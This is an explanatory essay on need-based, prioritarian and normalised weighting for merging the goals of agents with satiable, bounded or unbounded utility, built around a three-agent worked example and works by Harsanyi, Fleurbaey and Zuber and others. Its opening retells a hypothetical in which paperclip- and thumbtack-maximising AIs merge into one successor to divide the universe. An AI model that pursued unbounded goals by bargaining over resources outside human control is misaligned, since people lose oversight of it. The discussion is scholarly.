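# Need-based and prioritarian weighting for agents with unbounded utility functions

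## Merging agents' goals and the shapes those goals can take

Need-based and prioritarian weighting are rules for deciding how much each party's goals should count when several parties share one decision or one stock of resources. A need-based rule favours parties that would be harmed by going without. A prioritarian rule gives more weight to a gain of a given size the worse off its recipient is. Philosophers and economists developed both kinds of rule for dividing things like income and medical care among people, who are fairly alike in how much they can use. The rules are much harder to apply when one member of a group needs only modest resources to complete its goal and another could use every galaxy within reach.

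Groups of that kind appear mainly in writing about advanced AI. *Values handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, repeats a story by the blogger Scott Alexander. Humans have made an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have made one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. War would burn resources and might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party, so they rewrite themselves into a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". The successor has a merged objective, which the parties agree to pursue in place of their separate ones.

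In Alexander's story, strength sets the proportions, but other criteria could. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Bostrom lists some conceivable ways of weighting civilisations: one vote each, one vote per joule of free energy, more votes for the more powerful, or more votes for those with certain kinds of preferences. He adds that a newcomer should not pick whichever scheme it finds fairest and insist on it. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes dividing funds among groups according to their size and "the magnitude of their need", and contrasts this with bringing the groups together to find a solution they would all accept.

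If someone at the negotiation proposes weighting by need, the parties have to agree on what the weights would multiply before anyone can judge the proposal.

### Utility and its arbitrary units

The standard way to represent an agent's goals is a utility function, which records the agent's preferences as numbers. Preferences over gambles determine how far apart those numbers are. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives an example with fruit. Someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. If coconuts have utility 0 and bananas have utility 1, the utility of a strawberry is the probability *s* at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. If *s* is a half, strawberries lie midway between the other two. If the person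 would swap a strawberry for a slim chance of a banana, strawberries lie close to coconuts.

The construction works for any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles never reverses the agent's ranking of them (independence). Any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed if its probability is small enough (continuity). For such an agent, the utility of a gamble equals its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

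The 0 and the 1 came from an arbitrary choice of coconuts and bananas as endpoints. Other endpoints would yield other numbers, related to the old ones by

new utility = *a* × old utility + *b*, with *a* greater than zero,

much as Fahrenheit relates to Celsius. Both sets of numbers describe the same agent equally well. Ratios of differences survive the change: if the step from strawberry to banana is three times the step from coconut to strawberry on one scale, it is three times as large on all of them. Comparisons between agents have no such protection, because each agent's scale comes from its own gambles alone. "The thumbtack AI gained 5 and the paperclip AI gained 3" has no content until someone lays down a rule for lining up the two scales, and the choice among such rules is a dispute of its own.

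The word "utility" can also mislead. *Lessons from economics* points out that it sometimes denotes a person's well-being, but economists also use it in a quite different sense, which leads to mistakes. Below, "utility" always means the record of an agent's preferences, and "well-being" means how well things are going for the agent. An AI could have definite preferences about paperclips even if it were unclear whether anything was good or bad *for* it.

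### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result that constrains any merged objective. Suppose that each agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms and that the merged objective satisfies them too. Suppose also that the merged objective respects unanimity: it ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever every agent does, and strictly higher if, in addition, some agent strictly prefers it. Then the merged objective must rank options by a weighted sum of the agents' utilities:

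*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … , with every weight positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's derivation shows why unanimity about gambles forces a merged objective to add up the agents' utilities. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, though both rank bananas first and coconuts last. In one coin-flip gamble, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple and a half chance of a coconut either way, so she is indifferent between the gambles. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, so by unanimity the merged objective must be indifferent too. If coconuts for both has a value of zero, it follows that the value of pleasing both at once equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone. When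 Bob's coconut stays fixed, the merged objective has to follow Ann's own preferences, so the value of pleasing Ann alone is her utility times a constant, which is her weight.

A critic who cares about equality will object to the coin step, because the theorem treats the two arrangements as equally good even though the first always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the second never does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, acknowledges that anyone who values equality in itself has a principled reason to reject unanimity about gambles, as opposed to unanimity about final outcomes. The objection also applies to rules that favour the worse off.

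The theorem leaves the weights open, which is a problem because the agents' units are arbitrary. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that one can always choose the agents' scales so that the scales absorb the weights. Doubling Ann's weight, for example, is mathematically the same as halving the size of her unit. A proposal to give the needier agent double weight is therefore incomplete without a baseline for the doubling. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts this criticism and holds that if well-being is comparable between individuals, the theorem supports some weighted sum of it, but equal weighting needs a further argument.

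*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a companion result in the other direction, for a single machine that acts for several principals, the people or organisations whose interests it serves. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one principal without being worse for another. If the machine can randomise between policies, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities for some set of weights. So a group that chooses a Pareto-optimal policy acts as though it had chosen weights, whatever procedure it followed.

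### Why weights alone give everything to one party

Maximizing a weighted sum of the two AIs' utilities does not produce Alexander's 60-40 mix. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, each AI's utility is the number of units that go into its product, and the paperclip AI has a weight of 0.6 and the thumbtack AI 0.4. Each unit adds 0.6 to the merged objective if it becomes paperclips and 0.4 if it becomes thumbtacks. A 60-40 split scores 36 + 16 = 52, while using everything for paperclips scores 60, so the successor makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI gets nothing from this merger, so it would do better to fight a war it had a 40% chance of winning, unless the war destroyed nearly everything.

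*Respecting your local preferences* describes the same outcome inside one person, two-thirds of whom wants to save the world and one-third of whom wants to play video games. The world-saving part reasons that it should get all of the person's time because 2/3 is bigger than 1/3. That proposal fails, and the two parts end up bargaining.

Weighting by need instead of power doesn't soften this. If the thumbtack AI is the needier of the two and gets the 0.6, the successor makes only thumbtacks. The choice of units can also decide the outcome. Suppose the thumbtack AI has a weight of 0.4, one unit of resources makes ten thumbtacks, and someone measures that AI's utility in thumbtacks instead of units of resources. Each unit spent on thumbtacks then adds 4 to the weighted total, compared with 0.6 for the other AI's goal, so the successor again makes only thumbtacks.

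Two linear agents (agents whose utility rises in proportion to resources) can share, but this requires something besides the weights. If resources differ in what they yield, maximising the weighted sum assigns each one to the goal it serves better, after weighting. For example, with weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, an asteroid goes to thumbtacks if it yields more than one and a half times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. The parties could also divide the stock or draw lots for it. Or they could maximise something other than a sum, such as the product of their utilities, which is used in bargaining theory. According to *Unpacking geometric rationality*, an agent that maximises this product can strictly prefer a random mixture to any single option, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility always finds some single option at least as good as any mixture.

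Diminishing marginal utility, where each further unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, changes the outcome even if the weights stay the same. Critch and Russell give two people, Alice and Bob, the same preferences about cake: no cake is worth 0, half a cake 20 and a whole cake 30. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, giving Alice the whole cake scores 18, giving it to Bob scores 12, and splitting it evenly scores 20. The same weights that resulted in one AI getting the universe now result in an even split, as does any weight for Alice between one third and two thirds.

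Critch and Russell built the example for a different purpose, to show that fixed weights fail when the parties have different beliefs. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the machine gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from a sure split. But no fixed weights can yield this policy, because giving Alice everything requires her weight to be at least two thirds, and giving Bob everything requires it to be at most one third. As evidence comes in, the weights have to shift towards the party whose predictions did better. If the parties disagree about the facts, a weight based on need could only be a starting point, unless they were willing to pass up bets that both of them want.

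### Four shapes of goal

How a weighted sum behaves thus depends heavily on how each agent's utility changes with resources. People commonly run together four different possibilities.

A goal is *satiable* if some finite amount of resources satisfies it completely, and *insatiable* if more is always better. An insatiable goal can still have *bounded* utility, which keeps rising but never passes a fixed ceiling, as when each further unit closes a tenth of the remaining gap to that ceiling. *Unbounded* utility has no ceiling, but it may still rise slowly. Under a logarithmic utility function, every doubling of a large stock adds about the same amount, so returns diminish steeply even though the total eventually exceeds any given number. Under a *linear* function, returns don't diminish, because each unit adds the same amount of utility.

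All of this holds on any choice of zero and unit, because the shapes are facts about the agent's preferences over gambles. This is least intuitive for boundedness. An agent that prefers a banana to a coconut has utility unbounded above if, for any probability, however small, some prize is good enough that the agent would trade the banana for a gamble that gives the prize with that probability and the coconut otherwise. If the agent's utility is bounded above, there is a probability below which no prize is good enough for it to make that trade.

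A double-or-nothing bet illustrates the contrast between satiable and insatiable goals. Suppose an agent that controls the whole world can take a bet with a 50% chance of doubling what it has and a 50% chance of losing it all. A linear agent is indifferent, because the bet's expected value equals what it already has, and it accepts if the odds improve slightly. An agent whose satiable goal the world already satisfies would gain nothing by winning and could lose everything, so it declines. The last column of the table gives the probability of winning that an agent with 50 units would need before it staked them all on the same kind of bet.

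| Shape | An example, for *x* units | Is more always better? | Is there a ceiling? | Chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent to the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | *x*/10 up to 10 units, then 1 | No | Yes, and 10 units reach it | 100% |
| Bounded, never satiated | 1 − e^(−*x*/10) | Yes | Yes, but no amount reaches it | 99.3% |
| Unbounded, diminishing returns | ln(1 + *x*) | Yes | No | 85.2% |
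| Linear | *x* | Yes | No | 50% |

The satiable agent and the bounded one are nearly indistinguishable in that column, though the bounded agent would always take another unit if it could do so without giving anything up. Asking whether an agent wants more is therefore a poor way to find out what it would risk or give up for it.

Real goals are usually mixtures. If Anyone Builds It, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, gives oxygen as an example of a satiable preference. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land stockpiles oxygen canisters. Wealth and acclaim are less satiable, and the wish to improve the world may not be satiable at all. An agent with one satiable want and one insatiable want is insatiable overall. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run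 effects of AI, adds that the balance between wants changes with wealth. Self-interested wants typically have steeply diminishing returns, so as people become very rich, their spending should shift to whichever of their preferences diminish slowest. Those preferences need not be generous, since somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want galaxies as collector's items. A person who looks easy to satisfy at one level of wealth can therefore look close to linear at another.

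There is less reason to expect artificial agents' goals to have any particular shape. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. His examples are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimal places of pi indefinitely, and maximising the number of paperclips. The first goal looks satiable because the number of grains is finite. Pi has infinitely many digits, but the goal's description doesn't specify whether the agent values the millionth digit as much as the first.

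The shapes of agents' goals affect how much the agents must give up to compromise. Forethought argues that many easily satiable views could be almost fully satisfied with a very small share of cosmic resources. It expects little gain from trade between views that are linear in resources, except where one use of resources happens to serve both.

### Three agents and 100 units

A small example makes it possible to compare rules. Three agents, S, B and L, have 100 units of resources to divide.

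- S has a satiable goal. Ten units satisfy it completely, and anything less achieves it in proportion, so five units give S a utility of 0.5. (This is an assumption. If S needed ten units to build one indivisible machine, nine would be worth nothing.)
- B has a bounded goal that no amount satisfies, with utility 1 − e^(−*x*/10). Ten units bring B to 0.63, twenty to 0.86 and thirty to 0.95.
- L is linear. Each unit adds the same amount, and the size of that amount relative to the utilities of S and B depends on a scale that nobody has yet fixed.

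An equal division gives each agent 33⅓ units. S has more than three times what it can use. B is at 0.96 and would lose little by giving up a few units. L has a third of what it could get from the whole stock. Almost any rule will take the surplus from S, since S loses nothing by it. Rules differ over the units that two agents can both use, and there are at least three reasons for giving such a unit to one agent rather than another.

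Diminishing marginal utility is one reason a merged goal can favour an agent who has little. B's sixth unit adds 0.058 to its utility and its thirtieth adds 0.005. Once the parties have a common scale, a plain sum with equal weights will favour B while B has little, and favour B less as B's holding grows. This happens only because of B's preferences, since the sum gives no extra weight to the poor. The sum never favours L for being poor, because L's first unit adds as much to L's utility as its hundredth.

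Prioritarians give a gain more moral weight the worse off its recipient is. They apply a concave function *g*, one that flattens as it rises, to each party's well-being before summing. If *g* is the square root, raising one person from 0 to 0.25 counts as much as raising another from 0.25 to 1. Priority can therefore favour L where diminishing marginal utility cannot, if L is the worst off of the three. A plain sum requires a common scale only for comparing the sizes of gains. A prioritarian also has to know who is worse off, so the scale must fix everyone's zero as well as everyone's unit.

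Prioritarian weighting seems to conflict with Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem's weights are constant, while a priority weight falls as its recipient becomes better off. How serious the conflict is depends on whether well-being and utility are the same quantity. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had shown only that overall good is a sum of utilities derived from gambles, and had not connected those utilities with well-being. If they are right, an agent's utility might be a concave function of its well-being, and a sum of utilities would already favour the worse off. Greaves replies that "well-being" never referred to one precise numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to adopt the scale derived from gambles. On that reading, a prioritarian must give up one of the theorem's premises.

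Need is a claim based on harm. Suppose S wants its ten units to repair a cooling system, without which its hardware will fail, or suppose it wants them to complete a set of ten ornaments. S has the same utility function in both cases and might be equally well off at the start, but only the first case looks like a need. Someone who weights by need must therefore know things about S that can't be inferred from its preferences, including what would happen to it without the units.

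Among people, the three reasons usually support giving to the same person. A hungry person gets more out of a loaf than a well-fed one, is usually worse off, and will come to harm without it, so it seldom matters which reason someone has for giving them the loaf. It matters a good deal with S, B and L. Suppose S has 10 units, B has 30 and L has 60. S has all it wants, and B has 95% of the utility it could ever have. L has more units than the other two together, but it would gain as much from the next unit as it did from its first and is no nearer to having enough.

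## Does serving satiable goals first maximise total satisfaction?

A natural plan for S, B and L is to give S its ten units, provide for B next, and leave the rest to L. Ten units satisfy S fully, while L loses little by giving up ten out of a hundred. If this reasoning holds, maximising total satisfaction already favours S, without a separate principle about need or the worst off.

The argument's weak point is its claim that L would "hardly miss" what it loses. L's utility is linear, so losing ten units reduces it ten times as much as losing one. Whether that loss is larger or smaller than S's gain depends on how we match L's utility scale to S's. A rule for matching them is called a normalisation. It fixes the zero and the unit of each agent's utility so that sums across agents are meaningful. Economists and philosophers have proposed several normalisations. Some put S first, some leave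 S and L tied, and most have difficulty with either unbounded or satiable goals.

### Scaling from worst to best

The best-known normalisation gives each agent's worst outcome the value 0 and its best outcome the value 1. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these normalised values. Its main theoretical support comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method using only the order of each person's preferences can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions, let the method use preferences over gambles, and found that only relative utilitarianism met the new list. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's axioms, for cases where two people have opposed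 preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

Suppose S and L are the only agents. Each agent's worst outcome is to get nothing. S's best is to get ten units or more, and L's best is to get all 100. So each of S's first ten units adds 1/10 to the total, and each of L's units adds 1/100. Giving S 10 units and L 90 maximises the total, at 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If L got everything, the total would be 1.0.

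B comes between the other two. Its marginal utility (the utility it gains per extra unit) starts at 1/10 and falls to 1/100, the same as L's, at about 23 units. The three agents therefore get 10, 23 and 67 units, for a total utility of 2.57.

Serving S first gives the higher total, but not because S needs little. Take any goal that needs *k* units out of a stock of *T*, and suppose that progress towards it is proportional to resources. Each unit spent on it adds 1/*k*, and each unit given to L adds 1/*T*. Since *k* is smaller than *T*, every unit adds more when spent on the satiable goal, until that goal is complete. An agent that needs 90 of the 100 units therefore gets all 90. L gets the remaining ten, and the total is 1.1, compared with 1.0 if L gets everything. Ten agents like S would leave L with nothing. If the satiable goal has diminishing returns, completing it still beats ignoring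 it, but its last few units may add less than 1/*T* each, and those go to L.

L's weight also depends on how much there is to share. With a stock of a million units, one unit adds a millionth to L's normalised utility and still adds a tenth to S's. L doesn't go short as a result, because the others soon run out of uses for more: S takes 10, B takes about 115, and L gets the remaining 999,875. But the weight of a single unit in L's hands tends to zero as the stock grows, and if there is no limit to what L might have, L has no best outcome to call 1. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, make the same point about ordinary consumption: if people always want more and the amounts have no upper limit, nobody has a maximum utility. (B escapes the problem, since its ceiling can stand in for a best outcome that no amount reaches. L has no ceiling to use.)

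An obvious repair is to count only outcomes that the present stock allows, but the scale then depends on which outcomes are listed. Suppose someone adds a far-fetched outcome in which L finds another 900 units and keeps them. L's best outcome is now 1,000 units, so each unit it holds is worth 1/1,000. B's share of the original hundred rises from 23 to 46, and L's falls from 67 to 44, although nobody has found anything. Arrow objected to this kind of dependence on options that nobody will choose, and called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" (quoted in Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026, *Quantifying Inefficiency*). Dhillon and Mertens responded by starting with a set of alternatives broad enough to contain everyone's best and worst outcomes. That keeps the scale from changing, but it doesn't help with L, because a broader set only makes L's best outcome larger.

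Gonczarowski and Segev propose measuring each agent's range only across Pareto-optimal outcomes. If S and L are the only agents, no Pareto-optimal division gives S more than ten units, so L always has between 90 and 100. Each of those ten units is then worth 1/10 to L, and S and L tie. The size of the stock does not matter, since L's range is ten units wide whether there are a hundred units or a million. But B can always use more, so once B joins, some Pareto-optimal outcomes leave L with nothing. Each unit is again worth only 1/100 to L, and S gets its ten units. It is hard to see why B's arrival should decide between S and L.

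### Equal say

A different objection to scaling from worst to best is that it depends only on the extremes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, mostly discuss how to compare moral theories when someone is unsure which is right, but they intend their arguments to apply to people's utilities too. Their example is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. On the utilitarian theory, outcomes range from as bad as ten billion lives of agony to as good as ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. If both theories are scaled from 0 to 1, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if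 her confidence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

They propose to equalise variance instead, which measures how widely an agent's utility is spread over the possible options. One of their arguments is geometrical. An agent that rates every option the same doesn't affect which option has the highest total utility, so the distance between an agent's utility function and a flat one is a plausible measure of its influence. With *n* options, a utility function is a list of *n* numbers, or a point in *n*-dimensional space. The straight-line distance from that point to the nearest flat function is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so agents with equal variance have equal influence by this measure.

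Another argument for equal variance comes from voting theory. Giving a party slightly more weight raises its expected utility. If the same scale is used both to choose options and to measure that rise, the rise is the same for every party only when their utilities have equal variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the geometrical argument depends on how distance is measured. With another natural measure, it leads back to scaling from worst to best.

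To apply the rule to the three agents, someone has to say how likely each possible share is. Suppose that every share from 0 to 100 units is equally likely. S's average utility is then 0.95 and its standard deviation is 0.176. L's standard deviation, in units of resources, is 100/√12, or 28.9. After each function is divided by its standard deviation, a unit adds

0.1 / 0.176 = 0.569 for S, and 1 / 28.9 = 0.0346 for L,

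so S's units weigh about 16.4 times as much as L's. The corresponding figure for the worst-to-best scale was 10. Equal variance is kinder to S because nine out of ten possible shares leave it equally satisfied. Its utility varies little, so the rule stretches it. The division comes out at 10 for S, 26.7 for B and 63.3 for L.

S's advantage would be smaller if it needed more. The ratio would be 1.8 with a goal of 50 units and 1.03 with a goal of 90. The advantage would also be smaller if large shares were less likely. If nobody could get more than ten units, S and L would have identical utility functions over the whole possible range and would tie. But L could never come out ahead if both agents faced the same likelihoods, because S's utility is L's with a cap, and capping a quantity never increases its variance.

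Equal variance handles unbounded utility better than the worst-to-best scale because it doesn't require a best outcome, but it does require very large holdings to be improbable enough. If the chance of L having at least *x* units falls only in proportion to 1/*x*², the variance of L's utility is infinite, and dividing by it leaves L with no weight. The weight given to a unit that L actually has can therefore depend on guesses about holdings that L will almost certainly never have.

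The case for the rule is also weaker than two supporting arguments might suggest. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three philosophers, reports that an attempt to find a principled way to normalise each agent separately "failed" in a certain sense. It adds that a normalisation without a dictator can be neither independent of irrelevant alternatives nor immune to lying. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a two-player example in which a compromise based on equal variance leaves one player expecting to do worse than with no compromise, so giving players an equal say does not guarantee that each has a reason to take part.

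### Matching the value of a unit

One can also match what a small amount of resources is worth to each agent at a particular level, rather than matching whole ranges. The simplest choice is the first unit, which means scaling L so that its first unit counts as much as B's. B's marginal utility drops as soon as it has anything, while L's stays constant, so maximising the total gives everything to L. S has constant returns up to ten units, so it ties with L for those ten, and the total is the same whoever gets them. If S had diminishing returns, as many satiable goals do, it would get nothing either.

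This rule is perfectly well defined for unbounded utility, and it is hard to imagine anyone offering it as a way to help the needy. Fleurbaey and Zuber's version is more appealing. They match marginal utilities at a poverty line, *z*, and then maximise

*W* = *u*₁(*x*₁)/*u*₁′(*z*) + *u*₂(*x*₂)/*u*₂′(*z*) + … ,

where *u*′(*z*) is an agent's marginal utility when it has *z* units. Put the line at five units. Below the line, B's marginal utility is higher than L's, by a factor of about 1.65 at zero. At five units the two are equal, and above that B's is lower. B gets 5 units and L gets 95. (S again ties with L, this time for up to ten of L's 95.)

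They give two arguments for matching slopes there. One starts from the principle that transferring money from somebody above the poverty line to somebody below it never makes things worse, provided neither of them crosses the line. Together with unanimity about gambles, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and the assumption that nobody has increasing returns, this principle rules out every formula except the one above. The principle is deliberately weak. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that a stronger one, which counts every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement so long as it doesn't reverse their positions, conflicts with unanimity as soon as two people have different attitudes to risk.

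The other argument compares how well off different populations are. An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, which for these agents is the same as having diminishing marginal utility. Fleurbaey and Zuber hold that if two societies face the same gamble, in which everyone ends up equally rich or everyone ends up equally poor, the society with the more risk-averse members is worse off, because risk burdens them more. They also assume that there is a critical level of consumption at which, if everyone has exactly that much, adding one more person at that level makes no difference. Together with unanimity, these conditions again require equal slopes, now at the critical level. This derivation works even if some people love risk.

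Their criticism of the worst-to-best scale rests on the same considerations. On that scale, a risk-averse person has higher utility than a less risk-averse one at every level of consumption between the extremes. With 33 units each, B is at 0.96 and L at 0.33. The scale therefore implies that a society is better off with more members like B, even when it faces a gamble that B dislikes and L doesn't mind. They also prove that, for any per-person stock, there is some set of preferences for which the best division on this scale gives one individual nearly everything and the others nearly nothing.

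One way to get that result is to combine L with several agents like B who are far easier to satisfy. A thousandth of a unit might bring each of them close to its ceiling, so L would get almost the whole stock. This division of holdings is shocking, but it gives nearly everyone nearly all they could want. Fleurbaey and Zuber are thinking of human consumption, where it seems reasonable to say that a person with next to nothing is poor, whatever their attitude to gambles. It is less clear what to say about an agent whose goal really takes only a thousandth of a unit.

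Fleurbaey and Zuber also discuss a compromise between the two methods, proposed by Matthew Adler, a scholar of law and public policy. It sets utility at 0 for the worst outcome and at 1 for the poverty line, so it needs no best outcome and works for L. But it equalises the average value of the units below the line, not the value of the last one. With the line at five, B's marginal utility falls to L's when B has only 2.4 units. B stops there, at less than half the poverty line, and L takes nearly all the rest. This illustrates their complaint that a very risk-averse person just below the line can have a weaker claim than a less risk-averse person above it.

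Equal slopes at a poverty line help L only to a limited extent. The redistribution argument assumes that marginal utility is at least as high below the line as above it. L only just meets this assumption, because its marginal utility is the same on both sides, so it gains no priority from being poor. If B has four units and L has none, the next small amount still goes to B, because B's marginal utility at four units is about 1.1 times its value at the line. If there are only five units in all, B gets all of them. If one linear agent has a thousand units and another has nothing, a transfer between them leaves the total unchanged. Equal slopes ensure only that, while L is below the line, nobody above it can have a stronger claim.

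The worst-to-best scale breaks down for agents that can never have enough, while the poverty-line scale breaks down for agents like S that have enough before they reach the line. Fleurbaey and Zuber assume that utility always increases with consumption, but S's stops increasing at ten units. With the poverty line at 20, S's marginal utility there is zero, and the formula divides by zero. A line below ten avoids this, but if a satiable goal levels off gradually, the weights depend heavily on where the line is. Suppose S's utility were 1 − (1 − *x*/10)² up to ten units. With the line at five, S's first small amount of consumption would count for twice as much as L's. With the line at nine, it would count for ten times as much.

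Fleurbaey and Zuber don't claim that their rule is the only defensible one, and they point out an unattractive result. Above the poverty line, the rule gives less to people who are more risk-averse. There is some evidence that illness makes people more risk-averse, so the rule would cover only part of sick people's medical costs.

### A common unit

All these rules equate chosen points on each agent's own scale. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, instead look for a common measure outside the agents. The simplest case is a good such that *t* more units of it always raise everybody's utility by *t*, whatever else they have. They extend the idea from physical goods to any repeatable change, such as shifting a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one. In their sense, agents' utilities are comparable if the same change raises all of them at the same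 constant rate. They prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons of this kind, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's conditions, must add the utilities up.

There is usually more than one possible unit, and different units give different sums. Using a shift in probability from the worst prize to the best as the unit yields relative utilitarianism. Using another kind of change yields the rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them. If the agents are varied enough and have preferences over gambles, every admissible rule is a weighted sum of expected utilities, the multiplying rule, or a rule built from the two. This rules out many scales but leaves more than one possible.

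There may also be no common unit, because one exists only if at every point some change would please everyone. This condition fails when agents have already divided up a fixed stock and all want more. Satiation is also a problem. Caradonna and Raines require that utility never go flat, and S's utility is flat after ten units. S fits their framework only if the options are gambles, since an agent that might not get ten units always prefers a better chance of getting them.

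Gambles do supply a common unit for S and L, but the comparison depends on how that unit is defined. The unit is a one-point rise in the percentage chance that an agent gets some reference amount, *r*, instead of nothing. This makes *r* units of the resource worth the same to S as to L. If *r* is ten or less, each unit is worth the same to both agents, and they tie. If *r* is 20, S can use only ten of the units, so each of those is worth twice one of L's. For any *r* above ten, the ratio is *r*/10. The worst-to-best scale corresponds to *r* = 100, with a ratio of 10, and matching the first unit corresponds to a tiny *r*. S comes ahead of L only when *r* is more than S can use, so anyone who thinks S should come first needs to explain why resources S would leave unused affect the value of its first ten units.

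The table shows how each rule divides 100 units among all three agents. Where S and L tie, S can receive any amount up to ten units without changing the total.

| Normalisation | S | B | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best, over 0 to 100 units | 10 | 23 | 67 |
| Equal variance, all shares from 0 to 100 equally likely | 10 | 26.7 | 63.3 |
| From nothing to a poverty line of 5 units | 0 to 10 | 2.4 | the rest |
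| Equal slope at a poverty line of 5 units | 0 to 10 | 5 | the rest |
| Equal slope at zero | 0 to 10 | 0 | the rest |

None of these puts L strictly ahead of S, but a scale that draws on something besides preferences could. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested treating the smallest difference each person can notice as equal in value for everyone. Call each such difference a step, and suppose S notices only whole units while L notices tenths, so that each unit is worth one step to S and ten to L. Giving L everything yields 1,000 steps, and serving S first yields 910. Fleurbaey and Zuber mention this approach alongside happiness surveys, and remark that it is far from obvious whether people's perceptions are comparable at all.

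*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) reviews why computer scientists who study voting and resource allocation nearly always normalise utilities. A sum of raw utilities favours the agents whose utilities are most magnified, and an agent could get every item by reporting enormous values. Researchers also have a technical motive, which Aziz calls somewhat "self-serving". They like to prove that a procedure always achieves some fraction of the maximum total, and there is little hope of proving this if utilities are unbounded. Aziz finds one guarantee that doesn't depend on the scale. If an outcome achieves, say, 80% of the maximum normalised total, then under any scaling, no alternative would still be better for someone and worse for nobody after everyone's utility from it was cut to 80%. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out much. When L takes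 all 100 units, nobody can gain except at L's expense, so the outcome passes the test even at 100%, although its total on the worst-to-best scale for S and L is only 1.0 out of a possible 1.9.

### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick raised a worry about adding up utility. He imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to sacrifice everything to such a being.

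Being insatiable isn't enough to make L a utility monster in Nozick's sense. L's returns never run out, as the monster's must not, but the monster also needs a scale on which each unit does more for it than for anybody else, and nothing in L's preferences supplies one. On the worst-to-best scale, S gets ten times as much as L out of each unit, for as long as S can use one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the monster as a possible reason to normalise. Even if one individual's preferences really are far stronger than everyone else's, one might think it unfair for that individual to dominate every decision, and so deliberately scale those preferences down.

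Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that something like Nozick's monsters could become real. They prefer the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they describe many ways a digital mind could be one. It might need few resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 months of life instead of one. A digital mind might also run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience thousands of years of life in a single year. It might feel pleasures more often than humans can, or more intensely.

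Two of Shulman and Bostrom's examples concern preferences. In the first, a mind has preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars, or that somebody press a certain red button at least once. On the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants, such a mind reaches perfect well-being with almost no resources. Some philosophers refuse to count preferences that seem unreasonable, but Shulman and Bostrom think that designers could avoid this objection by giving a mind ordinary wants, such as company, achievement or knowledge, that virtual reality would satisfy with few resources. In the second example, a mind has preferences of superhuman strength. Shulman and Bostrom find this harder to make sense of, because each agent's unit of utility is arbitrary. Methods that give every agent an equal say mostly rule out such beings from the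 start.

They see problems with those methods, however. Giving every set of preferences an equal say might give a thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind, and it ignores the feelings people go by when judging how badly somebody wants something. It also ignores how powerful each party is, so the stronger ones could find an agreement unacceptable.

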